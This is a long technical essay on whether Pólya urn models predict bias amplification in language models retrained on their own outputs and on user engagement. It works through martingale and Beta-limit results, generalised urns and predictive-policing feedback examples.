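# Does the Pólya urn predict growing bias in language models retrained on their own outputs and user engagement?

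## Retraining loops and what it means for bias to amplify

In a retraining loop, a company deploys a machine-learning model, logs its outputs and how people reacted to them, and trains the next version on that log. Chatbots, image generators and news feeds can all be trained this way. A common worry is that any bias in the first version will grow with each cycle. People often compare this process to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, making that colour more likely to be drawn next time. The question is whether the urn correctly predicts growing bias in language models retrained on their own outputs and user engagement.

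Take an assistant that can answer any question in one of two styles. Style A is short and confident; style B is longer and hedged. The company trains the first version on 1,000 answers that people wrote, 600 of them in style A. The assistant then goes to work, users read its answers and copy, rate or ignore them, and the company trains version two on the log. (Nothing hangs on style. A could as well be "he" and B "she" in stories about a doctor.)

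### Where the loop feeds back

One version of a model influences the next most directly through the text it writes. If version one writes 1,000 answers and they all go into the training set, version two learns version one's habits along with those of the human writers. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) use the example of photo tags in *Data Feedback Loops*. Users let a model label their pictures and post the results, and a later model learns from those labels.

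Users' choices can also shape the retraining data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) describe how the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request. The user enlarges one, and only the enlarged pictures entered the public dataset JourneyDB. An assistant that shows two answers and logs only the one the user keeps selects data in the same way.

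People who dislike style A may also stop using the assistant, leaving a log that holds mostly the reactions of people who like it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated this with a recommender system and two groups of users, 496 in the first and 504 in the second. The second group liked the item less on average. Users left when the system did not recommend it to them, and each newcomer joined a group with a probability equal to that group's current share, a rule close to that of a Pólya urn. After 10,000 steps, the second group had 89 members.

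Finally, users' preferences may shift towards what the model produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this by moving users' tastes a small step towards the model's average output each round. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models beliefs instead of tastes. The assistant learns what users believe and repeats it to them, and users treat the repetition as independent evidence, so they count their own opinion twice. With a hundred users, the whole group settles on a wrong answer once the users and the assistant each give the other's stated belief more than a tenth of its stated weight.

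A loop does not always make bias worse, though. In another simulation, Pagan and colleagues started with a system that underestimated one group's interest in the item, and the clicks it collected gradually corrected the error.

### How the developer builds the next version

The same log can produce quite different successors, depending on what the developer does with it.

One choice the developer makes is whether to replace old training data or accumulate it. If the developer replaces it, each new version trains only on the newest 1,000 answers; if the developer accumulates it, each version trains on those plus everything kept so far. Suppose a batch happens to contain 30 more A answers than expected. When old data is replaced, the extra answers raise A's share of the training set by three percentage points in any round. When data accumulates, they raise it by 1.5 points in the first round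 and by 0.3 in the ninth, when the pool has grown to 10,000 answers.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) made this contrast central to the debate about training on model output. In its language-model experiments, error on the original text rose round after round when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) calls replacement unrealistic for the web, since nobody deletes the old web when a new model comes out. That seems right, but a company that tunes its assistant on last month's conversations is closer to replacing its data.

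The developer must also decide where training starts. In continual training, each version starts from the previous version's weights, so version five can still have a bias toward style A that it picked up in round two, even if the developer has since discarded the round-two answers. In re-initialised training, every version starts from the same original model, so earlier rounds can affect it only through the data. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran both to separate the effect of the data from the effect of repeatedly updating one set of weights.

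Curation is the selection of some outputs for training because users chose, rated or engaged with them. Its effect on the assistant takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be A's share of the answers, and let the assistant draw two answers independently for each question. If both come out in the same style, that style enters the log. If they differ, the user picks A with probability *q*. A's share of the log is then

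*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*,

which differs from *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1). With *p* at 60% and indifferent users (*q* = 50%), nothing changes. With a mild preference for A (*q* = 60%), the share goes to 64.8% and a round later to 69.4%. With the same mild preference for B, it falls to 55.2%. So curation pushes towards whatever users prefer, which may or may not be what the model already does most.

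Reference data is training data from outside the loop, such as human-written text, that the developer mixes in at each round. Suppose half of every training set consists of human answers in the original 60/40 split, and users keep their mild preference for A. A's share still rises, but it levels off just below 65%, where the human answers offset the effect of the users' preference. Without the human answers, it would keep rising towards 100%.

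### Four outcomes that share a name

Saying that bias grew requires a bias statistic, which is a number tracked from one generation of the model to the next, such as A's share of the answers or the gap between the model's error rates for men and for women. People use "amplification" to mean at least four different patterns in this number.

A style's share of the answers can drift, meaning that it moves at random with no expected direction. An assistant with a 60% chance of answering in style A will seldom write exactly 600 A answers in 1,000. It will typically miss by about 15 either way, and if these answers replace the old training data, the next version starts from the new share. The share can also lock in, settling at a value determined by early chance or an early advantage. It can reach fixation, where it hits 0 or 100% and one style disappears, and the loop cannot bring that style back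 unless something from outside reintroduces it. Or it can amplify in the proper sense, which means it is expected to move further in the direction it already leans.

One history is not enough to tell these apart. Suppose a developer starts ten copies of the assistant from the same 60/40 split, lets each run its own loop, and records A's share in each copy at rounds 50 and 100. The figures below are invented to show the patterns.

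| Outcome | A's share in the ten copies, round 50 (%) | The same copies, round 100 (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 56, 66, 63, 52, 61, 60, 68, 55, 57, 62 | 52, 71, 60, 47, 66, 58, 75, 49, 63, 59 | 60, then 60 |
| Lock-in | 39, 80, 55, 67, 71, 45, 60, 49, 76, 58 | 38, 81, 55, 67, 72, 44, 60, 49, 76, 58 | 60, then 60 |
| Fixation | 100, 0, 91, 100, 23, 100, 8, 78, 100, 0 | 100, 0, 100, 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 100, 0 | 60, then 60 |
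| Amplification | 64, 67, 65, 63, 66, 66, 65, 64, 62, 68 | 68, 72, 70, 66, 73, 71, 69, 70, 67, 74 | 65, then 70 |

The average moves only in the last row. At round 100 the drifting copies are still moving apart, while the locked-in copies differ just as much but have stopped moving. In the fixation row, four copies have lost the style that was in the majority at the start, which is hard to describe as growth of the original bias.

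Taori and Hashimoto define bias amplification as the expected difference between the model's bias and that of the original human data, taken over all the randomness in the loop, so random increases and decreases cancel out. A company with one deployed assistant sees only one run of the loop, not the average. If its share of A rises from 60 to 70%, that result is consistent with every row of the table.

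Finding no amplification on average is also weaker reassurance than it sounds, because the average can hide large changes in most runs. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) fitted a bell curve to 100 random numbers, drew 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, fitted again, and so on. They ran this whole process 10,000 times. On average, the estimated spread neither rises nor falls from one round to the next. Yet it had shrunk to a twentieth of its original value or less in about 10% of runs after 100 rounds, and in over 70% after 500. The average held up because the spread grew enormously in a few runs.

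These outcomes can also occur together. Wei and colleagues trained an image generator on its own pictures, curated by simulated users who began with a strong preference for aeroplanes. Aeroplanes went from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users began by preferring cats, cats took over. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". The two runs together do show that an early advantage decided the result, but each run on its own shows only movement towards fixation. The initial bias was in the users, since the pictures started out roughly even across ten categories. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" more narrowly than this report does, for beliefs that become dominant and persistent while their rivals fade or vanish. This report also counts a share that settles permanently at 55%, even though it is barely dominant.

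### Bias is not model collapse

Model collapse is a general loss of quality or diversity in models trained on model output. In the best-known account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that when developers train indiscriminately on generated text, the rarer kinds of content disappear from later models. If the assistant collapsed, its answers would become repetitive or garbled, but the 60/40 split might not change. A could also climb to 90% without collapse, with every answer still fluent and varied.

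In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers, some about rising error and others about shrinking variety or missing rare cases. They also analysed a standard demonstration, in which someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The variety vanishes and the error grows without limit, but the error grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random, not because variety is lost.

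Results from Proskurina and colleagues show that the two phenomena do not always move together in a language model. They continually trained a small model on biographies it had generated and tracked a bias score, which measured how unevenly it recognised the professions of men and women. In one version of the experiment, the bias score rose from 13.2 to 18.8 in two rounds, while accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell only from 42% to 39%. By round five, accuracy was about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, and the bias score had fallen back to 13.5, so a model that has stopped working can look fairer. The experiment covers only one small model and one dataset, but it shows that neither measurement can replace the other. The two concepts overlap only at fixation, because losing style B altogether is also a loss of diversity.

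### The argument from the urn

The urn is the natural first model because it keeps the one feature all retraining loops share, the reuse of past outputs as training data, and drops nearly everything else. The urn starts with 600 red balls for the A answers and 400 blue balls for the B answers. Drawing a ball represents writing an answer, and adding another ball of the same colour represents logging that answer under accumulate. The model has no neural network to analyse, and mathematicians know exactly how it behaves.

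Spelled out, the argument that people draw from it goes like this:

1. The model produces outputs in proportion to its past training data.
2. Each output adds to its own kind in the next training set.
3. Nothing else enters.
4. Therefore bias grows.

Curation can break premise 2, since an answer that users reject adds nothing to the training data, and reference data breaks premise 3. Bias can also grow when premise 1 fails. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a set of photographs of health workers in which nothing visible separates the nurses from the doctors, and twice as many are labeled "nurse" as "doctor". A model that violates premise 1 by always choosing the likeliest label will label every new photograph "nurse", which increases the bias. A model that satisfies premise 1 by labeling at random in the proportions it learned will choose "nurse" two-thirds of the time, which keeps the bias steady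 on average. The argument that bias will grow relies on premise 1, so this example raises doubt about whether its conclusion follows from its premises.

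## What the standard Pólya urn predicts

The standard urn satisfies all three premises of that argument exactly, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Chance in the early draws determines each colour's final share, and the colour that starts ahead has no tendency to gain share.

The urn can start with any mix of red and blue balls, and every ball drawn goes back with one more of its colour. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) recounts that Pólya used this model to study the spread of infectious disease, among other things. Researchers describe such urns with a reinforcement matrix, a table of how many balls of each colour to add after each colour is drawn. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) defines the standard urn as the one whose matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means each draw adds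 one ball of the drawn colour and none of the other.

### Three draws by hand

Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. After a red draw, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After a second red draw, it holds three red and one blue, and the probability is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

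The chance of red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The chance of red, blue, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The remaining cases work the same way.

| Reds in three draws | Possible orders | Chance of each order | Chance in total | Red share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 20% |

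Three draws from this urn all match half the time, whereas three tosses of a fair coin all match only a quarter of the time. People have this rich-get-richer effect in mind when they compare retraining to an urn. Yet the four final shares average 50%, the same as the urn's starting share.

### Why the expected share stays put

This holds for any starting mixture, and the proof takes one line. Suppose the urn holds *N* balls and a share *x* of them are red, which makes *xN* red balls. The next draw adds a red ball with probability *x*, so the expected share afterwards is

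(*xN* + *x*) / (*N* + 1) = *x*(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1) = *x*.

A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (Laulin, 2020) starts from this property. Because it holds at every step, a color's expected share of the urn after a million draws is still its starting share.

The majority colour's share does not grow on average, even though that colour is drawn more often. With 6 red balls and 4 blue, red is drawn 60% of the time, and each red draw raises its share by 3.6 percentage points, to 7 out of 11. Blue is drawn 40% of the time, and each blue draw lowers red's share by 5.5 points, to 6 out of 11. These changes cancel on average because red receives 60% of the new balls, the proportion needed to keep its share at 60%.

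The same fact has a graphical form. An urn function is the rule that turns a colour's present share into its chance of being drawn next. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that for the standard urn this function is simply the diagonal line: a share of 60% gives a chance of 60%, and likewise for every other share. At no share does the urn push red up or down. (Urns whose function leaves the diagonal do push, and the next section takes them up.)

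### Where the share settles

The share does move in any single run, but new balls move it less as the urn fills. In an urn of 10 balls with 6 red, drawing blue lowers red's share by 5.5 percentage points; in an urn of 1,000 with the same split, it lowers it by 0.06. Laulin gives the variance of a single step as *x*(1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1)². Because this shrinks with the square of the number of balls, the variances of all future steps add up to a finite total. That total gets smaller as more balls are added, and the share converges.

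The value that the share of red converges to differs from run to run, which Pemantle calls the remarkable property of the urn. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches 50% in every run. In the urn, the share of red might approach 37% in one run and 81% in another, and nobody can predict the limit before the draws begin.

What mathematicians do know is the distribution of these final values. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* blue, the limit is a random draw from the Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, whose density is proportional to

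*x*^(*a* − 1) (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1).

Laulin credits the first proof to Freedman. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so a final share between 0 and 10% is as likely as one between 45 and 55%. Starting with more balls concentrates the distribution around the starting share.

*From trees to seeds* (2014) gives a formula that can be used to calculate how much the limiting share of red varies between runs. The mean share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the mean of its square is *a*/(*a* + *b*) times (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1). For 6 red and 4 blue, the mean square is 0.6 × 7/11, or about 0.382. Subtracting 0.6² = 0.36 leaves a variance of about 0.022, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.15. The other rows below use the same calculation.

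| Starting balls (red, blue) | Mean final share of red | Standard deviation | Chance that blue ends up ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 60, 40 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 600, 400 | 0.60 | 0.015 | practically zero |

All three urns start at 60/40 and have the same expected result. But in the smallest one, the colour that starts ahead loses its lead a quarter of the time.

The distribution of final shares depends on the size of the starting stock relative to what each draw adds. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) writes each Beta parameter as a colour's starting share divided by the ratio of balls added per draw to total starting balls. An urn that starts with 60 and 40 balls and gains ten per draw therefore has the same distribution of final shares as one that starts with 6 and 4 and gains one.

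Early draws decide most of the result. After *n* draws from an urn that began with *N* balls, the variance of the red share has reached *n*/(*N* + *n*) of its final value. For the urn with 10 starting balls, half of the final variance comes from the first ten draws and 90% from the first ninety. The urn also has no tendency to return to its starting share. If the first five draws from the 6/4 urn are all blue, red has 6 balls out of 15, and its expected final share drops from 60% to 40%.

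If the urn starts with many balls, a color's share barely changes, because any plausible run of draws of one color is too short to shift it much. Franchini considers the extreme case, in which the starting balls make up a fixed fraction of the urn's final size. As the starting and final sizes grow together, the final share becomes less random and approaches a constant.

The assistant from the opening example starts with 600 answers in style A and 400 in style B. If it behaved as a standard urn, its share of A would end within about three percentage points of 60% in 95% of runs. The urn changes after every draw, but a company that accumulates its data retrains only after a batch of answers. With batches of 1,000, the same version of the model produces every answer in a batch, so a chance run of A answers doesn't make A more likely until the next retraining. The expected share is still 60%,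 and the standard deviation falls from about 1.5 points to about 1.2. So if such an assistant went from 60% to 70% A, the urn's random variation would be a very poor explanation, and something else in the loop would have to be favoring A.

### Lock-in without amplification

In the standard Pólya urn, each colour's share drifts at first and then settles. No colour takes over, because every colour that starts with at least one ball keeps it, and the probability that its share shrinks towards zero in the long run is zero. The urn also doesn't amplify an initial imbalance on average, because the expected change in each colour's share is zero. The standard urn therefore doesn't support the argument that bias will grow.

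Lock-in can do a lot of harm without amplification. Ensign and colleagues model a police department that sends an officer each day to one of two neighbourhoods, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the recorded incidents. The officer records only the crimes discovered on patrol. Suppose both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The model is then the standard urn, except that patrols that find nothing slow the process down. If the records begin with one incident from each neighbourhood, there is a 20% chance that one of them ends up with at least 90% of the patrols. More data does not help, because the patrols determine where the data comes from, and the department never learns that the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate.

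If the records start at 60/40 because of past prejudice, the urn will on average leave them at 60/40. It doesn't amplify the average bias, but it also gives no reason to expect a system to correct a biased start as it learns.

### Each urn can look more biased while the average stays put

The expected share may be the wrong quantity to track, because an urn that ends at 80% red cancels out one that ends at 20%, even though both are badly lopsided. Someone who wants balanced answers may care only about the distance from an even split, in either direction. That distance does grow on average.

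An urn with one red ball and one blue starts with a red share of exactly one half. After one draw the share is either 2/3 or 1/3, so its distance from one half is 0.17. The average distance is 0.20 after three draws and 0.25 in the limit, where every share is equally likely. If a hundred companies started with balanced urns of this size, they would end up with visibly skewed ones, about half leaning each way. An auditor who measured only the size of each company's skew would correctly report that, by that measure, bias had grown across the industry.

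The effect is much weaker when the urn starts with a clear lean. With 6 red and 4 blue balls, the average distance of red's share from one half rises from 0.10 to about 0.15. With 60 and 40, it rises only from 0.100 to 0.101. While red is ahead, this distance equals red's share minus one half, and the average of that difference over all runs doesn't change. The average distance therefore grows only because blue overtakes red in some runs. The original bias has reversed in those runs, so it would be strange to cite them as evidence that an existing bias reinforces itself.

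Which measure to use depends on the harm. For one user of one assistant, an 80/20 skew may be equally bad in either direction. If the worry is that every assistant will exaggerate the same stereotype, the signed measure is relevant, and the standard urn predicts no change in it.

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, models a person whom courts repeatedly classify as high or low risk, with each classification affecting the next. The basic version is identical to a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour. Laufer then varies how many balls each decision adds. When a decision adds a tenth of a ball, people who all start at a risk of 50% mostly stay near it. When it adds ten balls, the Beta distribution puts about four-fifths of them below 10% or above 90%.

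That is a sound argument against auditing such a tool only once, since one early decision can affect all later ones. But Laufer also warns that a tiny bias can amplify over repeated decisions into observable differences between groups, and the standard urn does not support this as a claim about averages. Suppose a biased court raises one group's chance of a high-risk label by two percentage points, at the first decision only. That group's expected risk ends up 0.7 points higher in the basic version, and 1.7 points higher if each decision adds ten balls. The expected gap is permanent, but it never exceeds the original two points. For it to keep growing, the court would have to keep favouring one group at later decisions, which the standard urn does not allow.

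### In what sense the draws are independent

Each draw from the urn changes the odds for the next, so the draws are not independent. With 6 red balls and 4 blue, the probability that the first two draws are both red is 6/10 × 7/11, or 38.2%. If the draws were independent, the probability would be 36%.

The draws do have a weaker property, exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence depends on how many balls of each colour it contains and not on their order. In the table of three draws, for example, every order of two reds and one blue had the same chance, 1/12. This holds because rearranging the draws only rearranges the numbers multiplied to get the probability. Pemantle describes exchangeability as a stroke of luck, and most other reinforced processes lack it.

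By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence of two colours behaves as if someone had first picked a coin with an unknown bias and then tossed it forever. For the urn, the bias comes from the Beta distribution and equals the limiting share of red. Given that share, the draws are independent, and each is red with probability equal to the share. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, use this picture to explain how a limit can be random. The coin has a definite bias from the start, but a person who has seen only finitely many tosses cannot yet tell which coin it is.

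The extra 2.2 points over 36% in the example have the same explanation. Observing one red draw makes it more likely that the coin favours red, which raises the probability of a second red draw. The excess equals the variance of the limiting share.

The next draw depends only on what the urn holds now, not on how it got there. People sometimes call this independence, but the next two draws are not independent of each other, because the first changes the urn's contents.

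De Finetti's result implies that an urn that reinforces every draw produces sequences with the same statistics as a coin whose fixed bias was drawn from the right Beta distribution. No test on the sequence of colours can tell them apart, however long the sequence is. An intervention can, because adding fifty blue balls to the urn shifts later draws towards blue, while adding fifty invented tails to a record of coin tosses does not affect later tosses. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether an assistant's past answers influence its future ones would learn more by altering the training log and retraining than by studying the existing log.

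The coin also helps explain the martingale result. Franchini points out that the urn's rule is the ideal way to predict a coin of unknown bias. The forecaster starts with the balls as a prior guess, adds one for every observed toss, and uses the resulting shares as the forecast. If the forecaster now samples from the forecast and treats the samples as new observations, the result is an urn. The forecast will keep changing because the samples are random, but they contain no new information about the world, so on average they don't move it in any particular direction.

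### What the urn assumes

These results hold under five conditions, given here with their meaning for the assistant:

1. **The colours are fixed.** Every answer is in style A or style B, and no third style appears.
2. **The chance of drawing a colour equals its share of the balls.** The assistant writes in style A exactly as often as A occurs in its training data. This is faithful sampling, in which a model's outputs have the same statistics as the data it learned from.
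3. **Each draw adds the same number of balls, all of the drawn colour.** An A answer adds one A answer to the log, whether users loved it or hated it, and adds nothing to B.
4. **Balls never leave or change colour.** The company keeps every answer, and an answer from the first week counts as much as one from yesterday.
5. **No balls come from outside.** After the start, the assistant's own answers are the only new training data.

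The original argument left the fixed colours and the permanence of the balls unstated.

The proof that the expected share stays constant requires that draws be proportional, that both colours receive equal additions and that no balls enter from outside. If a red draw added two balls and a blue draw added one, the expected share would change. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that uses urns to study how bias evolves, interprets the rule that each draw adds only its own colour as a society in which children always inherit their parents' socioeconomic status. Any mobility between classes requires a different replacement matrix.

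Convergence depends on the balls staying in the urn with full weight. *A model for the Twitter sentiment curve* (Aletti, Crimaldi and Saracco, 2020) compares the standard urn with one in which older draws gradually lose weight. In this second urn, recent draws always matter, and the share keeps fluctuating instead of settling. The second urn predicted whether the next tweet in an Italian debate on migration would be positive or negative slightly better than the standard urn did, with a squared error about 2.6% lower. On a broader sample of Italian tweets, the two urns predicted almost equally well.

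## Urn variants that do push towards one colour

Red's share usually starts to move in a definite direction if draws stop being proportional to the shares, if one colour receives larger additions, or if balls enter from outside. Where the share ends up and how long it takes to get there depend on which of these changes occurs. The time can range from two dozen rounds to longer than the age of the universe.

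### A formula for the final share

A two-colour urn's reinforcement matrix has four entries, which can be fractions:

| | Red balls added | Blue balls added |
|---|---|---|
| After a red draw | *a* | *b* |
| After a blue draw | *c* | *d* |

Suppose a share *x* of the balls is red. A red draw changes that share by *a* − (*a* + *b*)*x*, divided by the new number of balls in the urn. A blue draw changes it by *c* − (*c* + *d*)*x*, again divided by the new number. Red draws happen with probability *x* and blue draws with probability 1 − *x*, so the average push is proportional to

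*f*(*x*) = *x*[*a* − (*a* + *b*)*x*] + (1 − *x*)[*c* − (*c* + *d*)*x*]

= (*c* + *d* − *a* − *b*)*x*² + (*a* − 2*c* − *d*)*x* + *c*.

Red's share tends to rise where *f* is positive and to fall where it is negative. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, proves that if the urn starts with some balls of each colour, the share converges with probability one, and its limit is a root of this quadratic between 0 and 1. If there are two such roots, the limit is the one where *f* slopes downwards. The only exception is an urn with *a* = *d* and *b* = *c* = 0, which is the standard urn. There *f* is zero everywhere and the limit is random. (Renlund doubts that the theorem is new, but had never seen it written down.)

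So outside that one exception, neither luck nor the starting mix affects where the share ends up. For example, an urn that adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other looks almost identical to a standard urn with large additions. But its *f*(*x*) is 1 − 2*x*, which has just one root, at 50%, so every run ends at an even split. Pemantle remarks that many people find this counterintuitive even after they understand Pólya's urn.

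### Why the average push decides the limit

Renlund's method, stochastic approximation, goes back to Robbins and Monro, who studied in 1951 how to find the input that produces a target output when every measurement of the output is noisy. They adjusted the input after each measurement, by smaller and smaller amounts. Similarly, each new ball in an urn changes the share of one colour by less than the ball before it.

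Every draw moves the share by the average push plus a random error, both divided by the number of balls. After *n* draws the steps are therefore roughly proportional to 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so even a weak push can eventually carry the share a long way. The random errors partly cancel, and their combined variance stays finite, as in the standard urn. After enough draws, the noise still to come is too small to matter, and the share closely follows the differential equation

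d*x*/d*s* = *f*(*x*),

where *s* is the logarithm of the number of draws, up to a factor that depends on how many balls each draw adds.

The solution comes to rest where *f* is zero. Such a point is stable if *f* is positive just below it and negative just above, because a share that strays is then pushed back. If the signs are reversed, the point is unstable. Pemantle proves that an urn cannot settle at an unstable point strictly between 0 and 1, because noise always moves the share off the point and *f* then pushes it further away.

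Because of the logarithm, the time the push has to act depends on the factor by which the urn grows. Growth from 1,000 balls to 10,000 gives it as much time as growth from 10,000 to 100,000.

### Unequal additions

The policing model of Ensign and colleagues behaved as a standard urn when both neighbourhoods had the same crime rate. Now suppose that a patrol discovers an incident on 10% of visits to the first neighbourhood and on 11% of visits to the second. On average a visit adds 0.10 balls to the first colour or 0.11 to the second. If *x* is the first neighbourhood's share of the records, then

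*f*(*x*) = 0.01*x*² − 0.01*x* = −0.01*x*(1 − *x*).

The roots are 0 and 1, and *f* slopes downwards only at 0. In the limit, all patrols go to the second neighbourhood, which has 52.4% of the crime. The difference in crime rates counts twice, because the second neighbourhood yields more incidents per visit and those incidents attract more visits. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards more of the records from heavily patrolled areas.

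The first neighbourhood never drops out completely. Franchini points out that in urns of this kind the losing colour still comes up infinitely often, but more and more rarely, so this is not quite fixation.

The push also doesn't depend on which neighbourhood starts with more records. Suppose past prejudice gave the first neighbourhood, where crime is slightly rarer, 60% of the records. Its share will fall to 50% and keep falling, so the original bias disappears and a new one grows in the opposite direction. The loop amplifies the real difference between the neighbourhoods, and it amplifies the original bias in the records only if both point the same way. The same applies to an assistant whose users keep style A slightly more often than style B.

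Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with figures from Oakland. For the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, they started the urn with 609 and 379 balls and used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. Police allocated in proportion to those rates would spend 56.7% of their time in the first neighbourhood. But across 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, with only discovered incidents added to the records, the simulated allocation converged to sending all police to the first neighbourhood. The same happened when they paired that neighbourhood with a randomly chosen one that had seven recorded incidents and an estimated rate of 2.36 a day.

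In these runs, unlike in the basic urn, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate the limited memory of PredPol, a commercial policing system. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without this decay. The limit is the same, but the urn approaches it much faster with decay, which removes the old records that slow the change. If every visit adds its average number of incidents, the first neighbourhood has about 94% of the balls after 1,000 days with decay and about 70% without it.

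In 300 year-long simulations of PredPol itself, trained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents, the predictions fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct rates. So the evidence for a complete takeover by one colour comes from the urn, not from the software it is meant to represent.

### Chances that rise faster than the share

A second kind of variant, the urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth, adds one ball per draw, as the standard urn does, but a colour's chance of being drawn need not equal its share of the balls. Instead, an urn function gives the chance for each share. The push on the share is the chance minus the share, so it is zero where the two are equal. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) shows that the share converges to a stable point of this kind, where the push corrects small deviations.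 If there are several stable points, early random fluctuations determine which one the share approaches.

Suppose each colour's chance of being drawn is proportional to the square of its number of balls. A colour with 60% of the balls then has a chance of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The urn function crosses the diagonal at 0, 50% and 100%, and the middle crossing is unstable. Pemantle describes how the economist W. Brian Arthur used urns of this type to model competing technologies. If economies of scale make a popular product more attractive in this way, one of two equally good products ends up with the whole market. The winner is random if they start level, but a product with a substantial early lead will nearly always win.

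People usually expect this behaviour from the standard urn, and it can be fast. An urn might start with *R* = 600 red balls and *B* = 400 blue. Red gains *R*² balls for every *B*² that blue gains, and along that average path 1/*B* − 1/*R* stays constant at 1/400 − 1/600 = 1/1,200. As *R* grows, 1/*R* shrinks towards zero, so *B* can never exceed about 1,200. Red leads by 10 to 1 when the urn holds about 11,900 balls, twelve times as many as at the start. A theorem by Herman Rubin, which Pemantle includes in the survey, confirms that after some random draw, one of the colours is never drawn again. The outputs have then reached fixation on the other colour, although the old balls of the losing colour are still in the urn.

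A worse product can also win. If blue's weight is multiplied by 1.1 to represent a small intrinsic advantage, red's share still tends to grow whenever it is above 52.4%, as it would be with a 60/40 lead. In the policing urn, by contrast, the colour with the larger additions wins from any starting mix.

A feedback loop can favour the leading product and still shrink its lead. In an example from Franchini's review, each new customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers what they bought. The customer copies the majority with probability *p* and otherwise buys the other product. If *p* is 80%, a product with a 60% share has a 58.9% chance of the next sale. This is higher than its rival's chance but lower than its current share, so the market drifts back towards an even split.

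The threshold is *p* = 5/6. Near an even split, one extra point of market share raises the chance of a majority among the three by 1.5 points. Customers who do the opposite cancel some of this, leaving 1.5 × (2*p* − 1) points, which is more than one point only when *p* exceeds 5/6. Above the threshold, a product's market share can settle at either of two stable values. When *p* is 90%, these are about 85% and 15%, so the leader gains share but never takes the whole market. If *p* is 100%, one product does take the whole market.

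For the standard urn, the corresponding figure is exactly one point at every share. This is the boundary between the two kinds of feedback, so a small change to the rule can completely alter the urn's long-run behaviour. A single urn can also have both kinds. Dosi and Kaniovski (1994), in *On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics*, review urns in which some shares attract and others repel, and in which the speed of convergence depends on the limit.

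### Balls from outside

Police records also contain incidents that residents report, and these arrive wherever the patrol happens to be. Ensign and colleagues give discovered and reported incidents equal weight and assume that both follow the true crime rates. For the two busiest Oakland neighbourhoods, the average additions are:

| | Added to the first | Added to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol in the first | 3.69 | 1.41 |
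| Patrol in the second | 1.845 | 2.82 |

The neighbourhood with the patrol contributes half its rate in discoveries and half in reports, which makes its full rate. The other contributes only half its rate, from reports. With *x* as the first neighbourhood's share, Renlund's quadratic becomes

−0.435*x*² − 2.82*x* + 1.845 = 0,

and its only root between 0 and 1 is *x* = 0.599. The first neighbourhood ends up with about 60% of the patrols, against a true share of 56.7%. The reports have reduced a complete takeover to an error of about three percentage points. For the neighbourhoods with rates of 10% and 11%, the same calculation gives the second 53.6% of patrols, where its true share is 52.4%.

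Here, too, the loop reduces the starting bias. The Oakland records began with 61.6% of the balls in the first neighbourhood, so the share falls slightly, to 60%. In the comparison with the random neighbourhood, the share falls from 99% to about 66%, while the correct figure is 61%. Because of the feedback, the reports only partly correct the records.

The outside balls help more when they have more weight. If reports count for 10% instead of half, the busiest neighbourhood's limiting share against the second busiest rises to 78%, and if they count for 1% it rises to 97%. Even a small share of outside balls prevents a complete takeover, but the share must be large to keep the result close to the truth.

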